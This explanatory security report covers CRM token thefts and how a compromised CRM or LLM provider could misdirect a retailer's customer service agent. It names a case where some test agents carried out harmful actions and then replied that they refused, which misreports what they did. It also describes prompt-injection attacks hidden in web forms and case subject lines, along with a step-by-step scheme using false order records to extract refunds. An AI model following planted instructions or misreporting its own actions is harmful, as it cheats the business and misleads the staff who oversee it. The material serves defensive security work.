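Salesforce has said after each theft that its own systems were not breached. It has an obvious interest in saying so, but Larsen and colleagues reached the same conclusion about Drift, as did Microsoft about the wider campaign, according to SC Media. Salesloft and Klue had good reason to blame Salesforce if they could, yet their investigations found that the tokens were stolen from their own systems. The evidence is weaker for Gainsight because nobody knows where the tokens leaked, though there is still no sign of a break-in at Salesforce.

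Salesforce has not reported a breach of its core platform in its public notices about these and related attacks. In October 2025, when criminals were trying to extort its customers, the company said it had no indication that anyone had compromised the platform. Its later notices describe other ways attackers got access, such as fake login pages, callers who pretend to be IT support, and public websites whose owners had given anonymous visitors too much access. These statements don't show whether attackers have broken into other CRM platforms, such as HubSpot or Microsoft Dynamics.

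The claim "not a platform vulnerability" is also narrow, because an attacker may not need a flaw if the normal settings are permissive enough. Salesforce accepted tokens up to eight years old. It also accepted Drift's tokens from Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from and that a chat product would normally have no reason to use. Parameswaran says long-lived tokens were common across the industry because frequent expiry breaks integrations.

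The distinction affects where a company should look for risk. Cloudflare could have reviewed Salesforce's security and still learned nothing about Salesloft's GitHub account. Switching to another CRM might not help, since Klue held tokens for HubSpot too. Each connected product gives attackers another company to attack, and the smallest may hold a token that grants as much access as the largest one's.

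A break-in at the core CRM platform could be much worse than one at a connected vendor, because it might reach every customer at once. Based on the evidence from Salesforce, though, it is less likely.

### When the agent's maker is a connected vendor

The example retailer runs its agent on its own servers, so the agent's CRM token stays there. Many companies would instead buy an agent from a specialist that hosts it for them. If the retailer did that, the specialist would become a connected vendor like Drift, storing the retailer's CRM token beside those of all its other customers.

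At 200 customers a day, the agent would need 1,000 days to look up 200,000 different people. Someone who stole the agent's token could probably export all their records in minutes, as an attacker did with Cloudflare's cases.

Suppose the theft happened on June 1 and everyone responded as quickly as they did in Cloudflare's case. The agent's maker would revoke the token on June 4, the retailer would hear about the theft on June 7, and its shoppers would find out on June 17. A shopper who had written in about a cracked kettle could have received a fake refund email more than two weeks before that.

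A hosted agent would also need a credential for the payment system. If only the maker's software enforced a $200 refund limit, a thief who stole that credential could issue larger refunds. The retailer would have to set the limit in the payment system itself, where neither the maker's staff nor anyone who broke into the maker's systems could change it.

Keeping the agent in-house avoids these problems, but the retailer's other vendors would still be connected. Its website chat product and mailing tool would have their own tokens, and a product it stopped using years ago might too. An employee might also connect an AI assistant to a work account without telling anyone, as happened at Vercel.

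The published accounts of these CRM thefts describe attackers copying records, not changing them. A customer service agent's token allows both, because the agent has to save drafts and update addresses. An attacker who stole the token could also edit the cases and contacts that the agent will read next.

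## Can a compromised CRM misdirect the agent?

A compromised CRM can misdirect the agent because the agent decides what to do by reading CRM records, and anyone who can edit those records can influence its decisions. Researchers have shown several times that instructions hidden in a record can take control of an agent. False facts without any instructions could also cause harm and would be harder to detect, but far less is known about how well that works.

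### How a record leads to a tool call

In the kettle example, the model receives the retailer's instructions, the case, the contact record and the order history as one long text. *A2AS* (Neelou, Novikov and colleagues, 2025), a proposed security framework for agents, traces prompt injection to this arrangement, in which trusted instructions and outside data share the context window (the text a model can take into account at one time) without a clear boundary between them.

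The model then chooses its tool calls based on everything it has read. The retailer's software can check that a $45 refund is within the limit, but it can't identify which sentence in the records led to the request.

Salesforce tried to avoid this problem in Einstein, the AI assistant built into its CRM. When an employee searched for records, Einstein displayed the results without having the model read them. Zenity Labs' *Prompt Mines* describes a way around this. The results stayed in the conversation, so the model read them when the employee asked a follow-up question. Einstein also displayed only the first three records, so an employee might never see a planted record further down. The retailer couldn't use Salesforce's design anyway, because its agent has to read a complaint to answer it.

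### Who can write to the records

A stranger can write to the CRM without logging in. Salesforce can turn a web form or an email into a new support case, and companies often put these forms on public pages. The stranger controls the wording, but the text normally appears in a new case as a customer's message.

If a connected vendor's stolen token has write access, an attacker can also edit existing records, including fields that normally only staff or the retailer's own systems fill in, such as whether a return has arrived. The change history would probably show the vendor's name, which wouldn't look odd if the vendor's product often updates records.

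An attacker who controlled the CRM platform could change any record and its change history. They could also send the agent an altered copy of a record while staff still saw the original. An employee who checked the case afterwards would find nothing wrong.

### Instructions hidden in records

Agentforce is Salesforce's product for building AI agents that work inside its CRM. In September 2025, the security company Noma disclosed ForcedLeak, an Agentforce flaw with a severity score of 9.4 out of 10. An outsider could hide instructions in a Web-to-Lead form, which companies use to collect details from potential customers. ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection* (2025) says the instructions went in the form's description field, which has room for about 42,000 characters. When an agent later processed the record, it could follow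 the instructions and send CRM data to the attacker.

Salesforce let its pages load images only from a list of approved domains, but the data got out because one of those domains had expired. According to the programmer Simon Willison, the researchers registered that domain and received data about sales leads in their server logs. Salesforce took back the domain, corrected the list and introduced a control called Trusted URLs, which, according to the security company PromptArmor, removes any link from an agent's response unless the link is marked as trusted.

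A year later, Zenity got past that control with a set of flaws it named SalesBleed. Poireault (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*, reports that the attack also began with a Web-to-Lead form and needed no login, stolen password or click. The data left through DNS, the system computers use to find a website's address. A DNS lookup can carry a small amount of data in the domain name being looked up. In its demonstration, Zenity took company names and deal sizes, but the agent's search tool could typically also reach accounts and contacts. Zenity reported the flaws in June 2026, and Salesforce finished fixing the gap in its link control on August 18.

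三村 (2026), in *Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性*, reports that an attacker could also use SalesBleed to make Agentforce post phishing messages in Slack, the workplace chat service. Employees would have more reason to trust a message from their company's own agent than an email from a stranger.

Both fixes mainly blocked ways for data to leave. The agents still have to read text from strangers, so an attacker may still be able to plant instructions. Causing a false refund or a changed address doesn't require getting any data out, so a control on links would not prevent either one.

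Zenity's work on Einstein shows this kind of harm more directly. The researchers assumed that a company had let Einstein update customers' contact details, which takes an administrator two clicks to set up. They split their instructions across the subject lines of four support cases because each line holds only 255 characters. When an employee asked for the open cases and then what the first one was about, Einstein overwrote every customer's contact details. The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits* adds that the new email addresses were on the attacker's domain. Each one contained the original address in coded form, so the attacker could tell who a message was meant for.

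Zenity Labs and Salesforce gave conflicting accounts of whether the flaw was fixed. Zenity Labs wrote that Salesforce gave no date for a fix and that the attack still worked. Salesforce told the trade publication SecurityWeek that it had fixed the flaw on July 11, 2025, according to The Decoder. The two accounts may refer to different dates or different versions of the attack.

Other companies' agents have had the same weakness. *A Copilot Studio Story 2* (Sharbat, 2025) describes how an email made an agent built on Microsoft's platform and connected to Salesforce give away data. *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks in Microsoft and Salesforce AI* (OECD, April 2026) records further flaws that Capsule Security found in both companies' agents, again exploitable through public forms. Researchers found all of these flaws, and none of their accounts describes a criminal using one against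 a real company.

If the example retailer's software didn't limit lookups to the customer who wrote in, a hidden instruction could put other customers' details into a draft reply. An employee who read the draft before sending it would probably notice them. But the software writes address changes to the CRM immediately, so nobody reviews those first.

### False facts without instructions

An attacker who can edit existing records can change a fact and let the agent do its normal job, without giving the model any instructions.

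Suppose the attacker has stolen a connected vendor's token that can edit cases, contacts and orders. They buy a $180 coffee machine from the retailer under a false name and keep it.

1. The attacker edits the order record to show that the warehouse has received the machine back, damaged, and that the customer is due a full refund.
2. They write in through the web form to ask when the refund will arrive.
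3. The agent's software fetches the case, the contact record and the order, and sends them to the model. All three agree.
4. The model returns a tool call to refund $180. Given what it has read, this is the correct decision.
5. The software checks that $180 is within the $200 limit and matches the price of the order. The payment system sends the money to the attacker's card.

Fifty such refunds would cost the retailer $9,000, and the attacker would also have fifty coffee machines. The stolen token gives no access to the payment system, but the agent has that access and uses it on the attacker's behalf. An attacker who can only write to the CRM can therefore do more damage at a company whose agent issues refunds.

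An attacker could impersonate a customer by replacing the email address in the customer's contact record with their own, then writing from that address to ask about an order. If the retailer identifies customers by comparing the sender's address with the record, the agent would take the attacker for the customer. It would share details of the order and might change the delivery address too. The attacker could then restore the original email address, leaving the change history as the only evidence.

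A filter for malicious instructions would not catch either attack. Such filters look for text meant to direct the model, such as an order to ignore earlier rules. Genuine records also contain "Return received, refund due", so a filter that blocked the phrase would also block genuine refunds. Detecting the false statement would require information about what was in the warehouse.

Using a more resistant model wouldn't help either, because the agent is supposed to trust the retailer's records. Neelou and colleagues propose tagging outside data and using signatures to check where each input came from. These measures could help against hidden instructions, but the false order record would pass the origin check because it does come from the retailer's CRM. The retailer would need a source that the attacker can't edit, such as the warehouse's stock system.

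This fraud would probably also work on an employee who read the same order record. But an employee who handled fifty claims for damaged coffee machines in a week might become suspicious, while the agent considers each case separately, with no memory of earlier ones. The agent also works at night and pays within seconds, so the attacker could finish before anyone looked at the refund totals.

A stranger can lie about a return through the web form, but the order record that the agent checks would contradict the lie. An attacker with write access to the CRM can change that record.

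### The DecodingTrust tests

In May 2026, Chen, Liu and colleagues published a broader set of tests in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*. They built working imitations of more than 50 systems, including Salesforce, Gmail, Slack and PayPal, and attacked agents that used them. The tests covered 14 fields of work, including CRM.

The normal CRM tasks fell into 11 categories, such as handling support cases, maintaining contact records, and processing payments and refunds. The attacks covered nine categories of risk, of which data theft and "dangerous actions" are the closest to the retailer's concerns. Dangerous actions include deleting records, exporting data in bulk and issuing refunds without the required approval.

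The researchers used two threat models. In the direct one, the user is the attacker. In the indirect one, which is closer to the retailer's situation, an honest user makes an ordinary request while an outsider plants malicious content in something the agent will read or use. An attack counted as successful only if it fully achieved its aim in the imitation system, for example if the data reached the attacker's account.

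Each test agent paired a model with a framework, the software that runs the model and its tools. The table gives the results for CRM tasks under the indirect threat model.

| Framework and model | Successful attacks | Normal tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.9% | 83.0% |
| OpenClaw, Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.2% | 82.4% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK, GPT-OSS-120B | 9.3% | 4.2% |
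| OpenClaw, GPT-5.5 | 32.4% | 75.6% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40.6% | 82.4% |
| OpenClaw, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 44.4% | 83.6% |
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.2 | 50.9% | 75.2% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK, GPT-5.4 | 53.8% | 78.8% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK, GPT-5.2 | 66.4% | 72.7% |
| Google ADK, Gemini 3 Pro | 69.9% | 86.1% |

The agents that resisted attacks best and worst were about equally good at their normal work, so a company doesn't have to accept a less capable agent to get a safer one. The exception, GPT-OSS-120B, resisted most attacks but could hardly do its normal work, and it probably also lacked the ability to carry out many of the attackers' tasks.

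With GPT-5.2, attacks succeeded about 15 percentage points less often in OpenClaw than in OpenAI's framework. The framework mattered much less with Claude Opus 4.6, which resisted most attacks in both frameworks tested.

For dangerous actions, the attack success rate ranged from 0% with Claude Opus 4.6 to 86.7% with Gemini 3 Pro. Some agents built with OpenAI's and Google's frameworks carried out a harmful action and then refused to do it. If the retailer's agent did this, it would pay a refund and then reply that it could not. An employee who read only the reply would think the attack had failed.

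These percentages show how often an attack that worked on one agent also works on another. Chen and colleagues developed the attacks against an agent running GPT-5.1, kept ones that worked, and tried those on the other agents. A typical attempt by a stranger would probably succeed less often, while an attacker who could practise on the retailer's own agent might succeed more often. Newer models have replaced many of those tested, so the spread between agents is more useful than any single figure.

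### What the tests imply about a compromised vendor

In most of the attacks, the attacker is an outsider who can send an email or fill in a form. The attack closest to a compromised vendor is tool injection, in which the attacker changes the text that describes a tool to the model. The researchers note that this requires a more capable attacker. It could happen if a company's agent loaded its tools from a vendor's server and an intruder controlled that server. The example retailer writes its own tool descriptions, so it would avoid this attack.

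In the CRM tests, attacks through tool descriptions alone succeeded more often than attacks through planted content alone. The rates were 55.2% and 39.3% against GPT-5.4, and 65.5% and 57.1% against GPT-5.2. Poisoned "skills", which are files of instructions that an agent loads for a particular job, worked on both models more than three-quarters of the time. The models seem more likely to act on material that appears to be part of their own setup. If that also applies to CRM fields that only staff normally fill in, an attacker with a vendor's token would succeed more often than a stranger with a web form, though the tests did not compare the two.

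Some of the attacks came close to using false facts. In one, the attacker planted an invented email thread implying that the user had already approved sharing some data. The agent assumed it had consent and sent confidential CRM data to the attacker. But the attacker still had to persuade the agent to do something unusual, whereas in the coffee machine example the agent only has to pay an ordinary refund.

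A low score in these tests is therefore good evidence that an agent resists hidden instructions, but little evidence of how it handles false records. Claude Opus 4.6 stopped about 96% of the attacks in Claude Code, but it might still pay all fifty refunds.

Nobody appears to have published a test in which an attacker with write access to a CRM changes only the facts in its records. It is also unknown how often agents notice that two records disagree, or whether they would detect a CRM that showed them one version of a record and staff another. The retailer could run a small test by copying 100 closed cases into a test CRM, changing one fact in each, and counting how many refunds the agent pays by mistake.

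## Which technical controls limit the damage?

After breaking into a vendor, an attacker still has to find data worth taking, hold a credential that opens it, use that credential from some network location, and finish before anyone cuts off access. A company can interfere with each of these steps even if it can't prevent the break-in. An attacker at the LLM provider can misdirect the agent without a stolen credential, so the company also needs to limit what the agent can do.

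### Holding less data

The easiest first step is for the company to search its support cases for passwords and keys before an attacker does. The thieves in the Drift case ran the same search. Larsen and colleagues suggest looking for terms such as "password" and "snowflakecomputing.com", and recommend TruffleHog, a program that finds secrets in stored text. The company should revoke any key it finds as well as delete it, since somebody may already have copied it. *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, by the law firm McDermott Will & Schulte, advises against sending passwords and keys through ordinary support channels unless the sender encrypts them separately.

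The search for secrets has to run regularly because new ones keep arriving. It misses secrets without a recognizable pattern, such as a note that the alarm code is the year the shop opened.

The retailer can also send its LLM provider less data. The model needs the complaint, item, price and delivery date to decide about the cracked kettle, but not the customer's surname, email address or phone number. The retailer's software could replace these personal details with placeholders before sending each request and restore them in the draft reply. An attacker who watched the provider for four months could still read up to 24,000 conversations, but most would lack the contact details needed to send a fake refund email.

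This takes some development work, and customers can see the mistakes, such as a reply addressed to "CUSTOMER_1". It also can't reliably remove personal details from what customers type. The customer with the kettle put a new address in the message, and the model has to read that address to act on it.

Deleting old copies takes even less work. If the retailer exports a folder of past cases to train its provider's model, it should delete that folder when the training ends.

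### Granting less access

Each connected product should have its own account in the CRM, with only the permissions it needs. If the chat product and the mailing tool share an account, the retailer can't tell from the logs which of them read a record, and can't cut off one without the other. A chat product that only creates new contacts doesn't need to read support cases. Without that permission, someone who stole its token couldn't use it to read any secrets in the cases.

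Read-only access prevents attackers from using a vendor's token to alter records. In the coffee machine fraud, the attacker used a vendor's token to mark an order as returned. This would have failed if only the warehouse system could write to that field. Read-only access does not stop attackers from copying records, which they did in all the CRM thefts.

In September 2025, Salesforce blocked most users from using connected apps that their company hadn't installed, according to its *Get ready for changes to connected app usage restrictions* (2025). This makes it harder to trick an employee into approving a fake app, as ShinyHunters did with a fake Data Loader. But people who had already approved an app can usually keep using it, and staff with either of two permissions can bypass the block. Installed apps work as before, so the change would not have protected a company that had installed Drift.

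Microsoft added a similar review to its security product, Defender. *Defending SaaS based applications against ShinyHunters OAuth abuse* (Microsoft, 2026) describes how Defender lists each app connected to Salesforce with its permissions, gives it a risk score from 0 to 100, and can pick out apps that nobody has used for 90 days. The retailer's forgotten mailing tool from 2019 should be among those unused apps. Somebody still has to read the list and decide what to do about each app, and some vendors may refuse to support a product with narrower permissions than they asked for.

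### Address allow-lists

With an address allow-list, the CRM accepts a vendor's token only from the internet addresses that the vendor uses. It rejects a stolen token sent from any other address, even though the token is valid.

The best evidence that restricting access to approved IP addresses works comes from Okta, which sells login and identity software. Okta used Drift, as did the hundreds of companies that lost data, and the attacker tried a stolen Drift token on Okta's Salesforce account. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) reports that every attempt failed because the connection came from an IP address Okta hadn't approved.

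Okta's case is the nearest thing to a comparison group in these thefts, since the vendor, the attacker and the kind of credential were the same. Okta is only one company, and it sells related products. But the conclusion doesn't depend on statistics, because Okta could see in its logs that the attempts had failed and where they came from.

Okta adds in *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) that it also used Gainsight and lost nothing in that theft. This is weaker evidence because Okta mentions no blocked attempts in that case, and its token may not have been among the 285 that the attacker held.

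The Drift attacker had been inside Drift's AWS environment and might have been able to get around the allow-list by sending queries from an approved address there. They had little reason to try, because hundreds of other customers accepted requests from anywhere. If most customers used allow-lists, more attackers would probably work from inside the vendor, which is harder and gives the vendor more chance to notice them.

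Okta says the work took significant effort, including routing all its employees through a private network with fixed addresses. The retailer's agent runs on a few servers of its own, so restricting its token to their addresses should take minutes. Restricting connected vendors is harder, because CyberScoop describes the job as manual, often laborious and dependent on every vendor's help, and Okta says many cloud services don't offer address restrictions. Drift and Gainsight had both published their addresses before the thefts, so their Salesforce customers could have used them to restrict access.

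If a vendor moves to new servers and the customer doesn't update its list of allowed IP addresses, the integration breaks, so vendors have a reason to discourage strict settings. *Avoid Connected App Usage Restrictions*, a setup guide from the software company Limio, says many integrations relax IP restrictions to prevent disruption. It also tells customers to leave refresh tokens valid until someone revokes them.

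Salesforce began enforcing IP allow-lists in its Marketing Cloud Engagement product on September 23, 2026, blocking logins and API requests from unapproved addresses, according to Martech Notes' *Salesforce Enforces IP Allowlisting in Marketing Cloud on Sept 23* (2026).

### Shorter-lived tokens

Salesforce now also sets rules for the companies that make connected apps. Salesforce's *Secure Your Connected Apps and External Client Apps* requires four controls in any partner's app that more than two customers use in their live accounts:

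- PKCE, a check that stops someone from intercepting the approval when an administrator first connects the app. It doesn't protect tokens that the vendor has already stored.
- Refresh-token rotation, which replaces the refresh token each time the app uses it.
- A 30-day idle limit, after which an unused refresh token stops working.
- An allow-list for refresh tokens, with room for 256 addresses in total.

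Refresh token rotation replaces each token when it is used, so a stolen copy stops working once the vendor's software uses that token. If the thief uses it first, the vendor's copy fails, which is a sign to the vendor that something is wrong. A thief who can still read the vendor's storage can copy each new token, so rotation works best when the thief has only an old copy.

The Gainsight theft involved such copies. If Gainsight was still using some of those tokens regularly, each use would have reset the idle limit, but rotation would have made the attacker's copies useless. Most of the other tokens should have expired under the idle limit.

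The new allow-list leaves a gap because it applies only when an app requests a new access token. Someone who steals a current access token can use it from anywhere until it expires, unless the customer has restricted ordinary API requests, as Okta did. At Klue, planted code was collecting both kinds of token, so rotation alone would have given little protection while that code was running.

Partners have to change their software to store each new token, and an app that runs several jobs at once may fail when two of them use the same token. These problems may explain some of the delays. Salesforce's page gives a deadline of May 11, 2026, but Lightico (2026), one of its partners, told customers that Salesforce would enforce the controls by June 25. Docusign (2026) was still introducing them in early August. The theft at Klue began on June 11, between the two deadlines.

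Online retailers may have a similar gap in their shop software. Shopify's *Expiring offline access tokens required for public apps April 1 2026* requires expiring tokens only for public apps created since that date. Older apps and custom apps are exempt, so a mailing tool that a shop connected years ago can keep a token that never expires.

### Tokens bound to a key

A key-bound token works only if the sender also proves that it has a particular private key. DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), an extension to OAuth, does this as follows:

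1. The vendor's software creates a private key *k* and a matching public key *K*. It never sends *k* to anyone.
2. When it asks for a token, it signs the request with *k* and includes *K*. The authorization server issues a token *T* that contains *H*(*K*), a hash of the public key.
3. With every later request, the software sends *T*, *K* and a fresh proof, Sign*ₖ*(method, address, time, identifier, *H*(*T*)). The method and address describe the request, and the identifier is a random value used once.
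4. The CRM checks the signature, confirms that *K* matches the hash in the token, and rejects proofs that are old or describe a different request.

A thief who copies only *T* can't produce the signature, and one who also captures an old proof can't reuse it to request different records.

Mutual TLS provides similar protection through the encrypted connection. Both machines present certificates when they connect, and the server ties the token to the client's certificate. The thief would also need that certificate's private key to use the token.

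Neither method helps if the vendor stores the private key with the tokens. The Drift attacker took tokens from Drift's AWS environment and might have found such a key there too. A vendor can keep the key in hardware that never releases it, but an intruder on the vendor's running server could still use the hardware to sign requests.

The larger problem is that both the CRM and the vendor have to support key-bound tokens. Okta offers DPoP to developers who use its services, but Salesforce's four compulsory controls don't include key-binding. The retailer can ask for key-binding when choosing vendors, but can't add it alone.

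### Limits on the agent's actions

An intruder at the LLM provider can bypass all token controls, because the retailer's own software carries out the altered tool calls. The retailer therefore needs to restrict what a tool call can do.

*Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (Sohail and Haider, April 2026) describes a design in which the model only proposes actions and the company's application decides whether to run them. Each action has a typed definition that lists the inputs it accepts, the permission it needs, the checks it must pass and the code that carries it out. The application shows the model only the actions the current user may perform, then checks the permission again and validates the inputs before anything changes. If a request could refer to several customers, the application asks the user which one they mean. A person must approve consequential actions before they run.

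The researchers tested permission filtering, validation and approval in a business application with CRM functions, using GPT-4o-mini, a small model. They gave the model 25 tasks, many designed to cause errors, first with these controls on and then with them off. The application's older security checks stayed on both times.

| | All controls on | Three controls off |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
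| Harmful changes to records | 0 | 2 |
| Time for a routine action | About 6 seconds | About 4.5 seconds |
| Tasks that needed a person's help | 8 of 25 | 0 of 25 |

The controls improved the completion rate partly because they returned useful errors. When a request lacked an email address and phone number, the error identified what was missing and the model requested it. Without validation, the model received only a general failure message and guessed.

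Both harmful changes affected the wrong customer. In one, a user asked to update John's phone number. Three customers were named John, and the model chose the wrong one and reported success. The application's older checks missed this because the user had permission and the data was in the right format.

The trial was small, and each task ran only once in each condition. Even if the controls made no difference, two harmful changes would both have occurred in the unprotected runs about a quarter of the time by chance. The researchers tested their own system, and they used an unreliable model rather than a hostile provider. The permission checks are still convincing because ordinary code enforces them, whatever the model returns.

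A hostile LLM provider could return a permitted action with valid but false details. The retailer can reduce this risk by having the model supply fewer details. Its "issue refund" action could accept only a reason from the model, while the software takes the order from the current case and looks up the price. An attacker then couldn't turn a $45 refund into a $200 one, because the model never supplies the amount. A "look up contact" action could return only the record of the customer who wrote in. Unlike signatures on responses, these limits don't depend on the provider being honest.

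The attacker could still request an undeserved $45 refund or change an address. The retailer can require approval for actions that are hard to undo. It could send a message to the old email address before changing it, and have an employee approve refunds. If 30 of the day's 200 cases led to refunds and each took a minute to check, the checks would take half an hour a day. Employees who approve hundreds of correct refunds may eventually stop checking them.

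The approval screen should show the actual tool call, because an attacker could falsify the model's summary of it. Sohail and Haider's design sends approved actions back to a remote planning service, which dispatches them. A retailer that doesn't trust its provider should keep the approved call on its own server and run that exact copy.

A daily limit helps when the records are false. Thirty refunds averaging $45 come to $1,350, so the retailer could stop automatic refunds at $2,000 a day. The coffee machine fraud would then end after 11 refunds in a day instead of 50, if no honest customers had been paid first. The same limit would delay genuine refunds after a faulty batch of kettles.

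The main drawback of the design is the care needed to write the action definitions. In the trial, one definition with missing default values caused five failures in a row.

### Noticing a theft

To notice misuse of a token, a company needs logs that show which app read which records and from where. Salesforce provides detailed logs through Event Monitoring, part of a paid add-on called Shield. In June 2026, Microsoft released a preview of a Defender upgrade that reads the logged events almost as they happen. It can raise an alert when a connected app connects from a new address, reads a new type of record or calls a new part of the API.

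Before the upgrade, Miller (2026), in *Defender Helps Discover and Remediate OAuth Attacks*, noted that the product could help identify harmful apps but not outright prevent their actions. Microsoft now lets customers set rules that respond automatically to a high risk score, which matters because an employee is unlikely to read and act on an alert during a four-minute export like the one at Cloudflare.

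Lists of attackers' addresses are less reliable than lists of the vendor's own addresses. Microsoft withdrew two addresses from its published list after learning that they belonged to a researcher. A connecting program's name can also give a clue, but an attacker can easily fake it. Larsen and colleagues found Python tools in the Drift thefts, and Datadog Security Labs reports signs of Python scripts in the Klue thefts.

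Volume alerts catch thieves who copy a lot of data quickly. In the Klue case, ThaiCERT reports nearly 1,000 requests in 15 minutes and copying that lasted more than six hours in some networks. An alert within the first 15 minutes could have saved most of the data in those networks. The alert should count records as well as requests. One query in the Drift thefts asked for up to 10,000 cases, and 20 queries of that size would cover as many records as the retailer has contacts.

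The retailer's agent normally looks up about 200 customers a day. An alert at 500 lookups would allow for busy days and go off after a thief had read 0.25% of the contacts. No alert threshold like this works for a mailing tool that copies the entire list every night.

The retailer can also plant canary records, which are invented customers with email addresses used nowhere else. Any message to one of those addresses means that somebody has copied the list. With 20 canaries, a thief who wrote to a random 10% of the contacts would have about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of reaching at least one. Canaries cost almost nothing, but they only give a warning after the theft, and they give none if the thief never writes to anyone.

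A company that keeps its own copy of its logs still has them if an attacker deletes the originals. In the Drift thefts, the attacker deleted query jobs, but this didn't remove the logs. Some vendors have no access logs ready for customers. RH-ISAC's *Icarus Threat Group Claims Salesforce Data Theft in Klue Supply Chain Breach*, from a security group for retail and hospitality companies, advises members to request the missing logs and warns that response times vary.

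### Cutting off access

Blocking an app in Salesforce ends its active sessions immediately. Working out what else to revoke takes longer. Gainsight's *Salesforce Security Advisory FAQs* lists 19 kinds of connection whose keys some customers had to replace. On February 13, 2026, 12 weeks after Salesforce revoked Gainsight's tokens, Gainsight began disabling keys that customers hadn't replaced.

The retailer's staff could rehearse revoking one vendor's token on a quiet morning and record how long it takes, who had the necessary permissions, and what stopped working. The exercise interrupts service briefly, and it will probably reveal at least one connection that nobody remembered.

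Vendors may also hold keys for the LLM provider. SecurityWeek reports a breach at Braintrust, which stored its customers' AI provider keys. One customer was affected, and three others reported suspicious spikes in usage. If the retailer gave each vendor a separate key with its own spending limit, it could revoke a stolen one without stopping its customer service agent.

Sometimes the CRM company disables a connected app before its customers do. Salesforce did this to the Klue app and, in November 2026, to the Nexla app (Martech Notes, *Salesforce Disables Nexla Connected App After Suspicious Activity*, 2026). This protects customers who haven't noticed the problem, but they also lose the product without warning. The retailer therefore needs a way to work without each connected app, even if that only means answering cases by hand.

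### Self-hosting and a second provider

The retailer could avoid LLM providers by running an open model itself. Nobody outside the company would then handle its prompts, unless the retailer rented the servers. However, it would have to secure the model server. NEAR AI's breach began with a flaw in SGLang, a program for running models that anyone can install. Some of these programs accept requests without a login unless the owner adds one. Strangers soon find open servers, as Liu and colleagues saw with their decoy relays, and thieves could likewise use an exposed model server for free.

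Self-hosting could also make the agent easier to trick. In the DecodingTrust tests, attacks succeeded far more often against DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open model, than against Claude Opus 4.6 in the same framework. Newer models may have narrowed that gap.

Self-hosting could also cost more. If a suitable server rented for $10 an hour, a year would cost $87,600 before wages, compared with the $60,000 the retailer now pays its provider. A company with much higher usage and an experienced security team might reasonably choose to self-host. This retailer would replace its provider's security staff with a few of its own, and the CRM and its connected vendors would be just as exposed.

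A second provider is easier to justify as a standby. After the breach, Cursor moved its model traffic away from Fireworks, while Notion had to switch off a feature. The retailer would need to test its agent regularly with the second model, because models choose tools differently. It could test with invented cases so that the standby provider held no customer data until the retailer needed it.

Sending every case to both providers could expose tampering, since an attacker at only one couldn't make the other's model produce the same false refund. But this would roughly double the bill and give a second company the customers' conversations. The two models' answers would also sometimes differ without any tampering.

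### Testing the controls on two thefts

The table shows how the controls might have affected the theft of Cloudflare's support cases through Drift and the theft of Cursor's agent traces through Fireworks. These effects are inferred from the published accounts, but Okta's experience directly supports the entry on Cloudflare's allow-list.

| Control | Cloudflare's support cases | Cursor's agent traces |
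|---|---|---|
| Removing secrets | Would have protected the 104 tokens, but not customers' contact details | Would probably have stopped the attacker from getting into Cursor's own services |
| Deleting old data | Would have reduced the number of cases stolen | Would have removed most of the traces, which dated from 2025 |
| Narrower access | Would have stopped the theft if Drift didn't need to read cases | Read-only access was already in place; a key limited to current files would have exposed less |
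| Address allow-list | Would probably have stopped it | Would have stopped it only if the attacker used an outside machine |
| Token rotation or expiry | Little effect on a thief with fresh tokens | Would have helped if the key had expired before the theft |
| Key-bound token | Would have stopped it unless the attacker also took the private key | The same, if the storage service supported it |
| Limits on the agent's actions | No effect | No effect |
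| Alerts | An alert at the first login would have allowed almost five days to respond | Cursor's monitoring did notice, but the attacker kept other credentials |
| Canary credentials | A warning after the theft, if the thief tried one | A possible warning before the attacker tampered with the extension |
| Second provider | No effect | Kept the product running, but didn't prevent the theft |

The agent limits have no effect in either column because both attackers were copying data. They help against false refunds and altered addresses, but no publicly known breach of an LLM provider has involved either yet. A retailer with little time should therefore probably start with secrets, permissions and allow-lists, then set the refund amount in its own software, because that change is small and the agent already handles money.

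## What can contracts and regulation do?

A contract can limit the data a vendor holds, require it to report a break-in, and settle who pays, but it can't keep an intruder out of the vendor's systems. Laws add some duties that the parties can't sign away, though many of the strictest apply only to financial firms.

A retailer that spends $60,000 a year will usually have to accept a vendor's published terms. These are normally a general agreement and a data processing addendum, which covers personal data. The table below compares Anthropic's *Data Processing Addendum* and *Commercial Terms of Service* with the equivalent documents from OpenAI and Salesforce. OpenAI (2025) last updated its addendum in December 2025. The table uses the May 2025 version of OpenAI's general agreement, but ConductAtlas (2026), an archive of company terms, quotes the same exceptions to the liability cap more than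 a year later. The CRM column uses Salesforce's *Data Processing Addendum* (2026) and *Main Services Agreement* (2026).

A subprocessor is a vendor's supplier that handles the customer's personal data, which makes it a fourth party to the retailer. An indemnity is a promise to cover the cost of claims that outsiders bring.

| Clause | Anthropic | OpenAI | Salesforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data use | No training on customer content | No use for developing its services unless the customer agrees | Only on the customer's documented instructions |
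| New subprocessors | Reasonable notice; 15 days to object | Notice by blog post, in the product or by email to subscribers; 30 days to object | Notice only to customers who subscribe; 30 days to object |
| Breach notice | Without undue delay, and within 48 hours | Without undue delay | Without undue delay |
| Help after a breach | Cooperation with the customer's investigation; details of the people and records affected | Reasonable help with the customer's legal duties | Reasonable efforts to find and fix the cause |
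| Audit by the customer | Normally once in 12 months | Once a year, where data protection law requires it | On site once a year, under set conditions |
| Security certification | SOC 2 report on request | Latest audit reports, once a year | SOC 2 and ISO 27001, kept up for the services that have them |
| Liability cap | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees, except for gross negligence or willful misconduct | 12 months' fees for the service involved |
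| Indemnity for the customer | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims |
| Exit | Return on request; deletion within 30 days | Deletion within 30 days | 30 days to request an export, then deletion |

### Data use, subprocessors and exit

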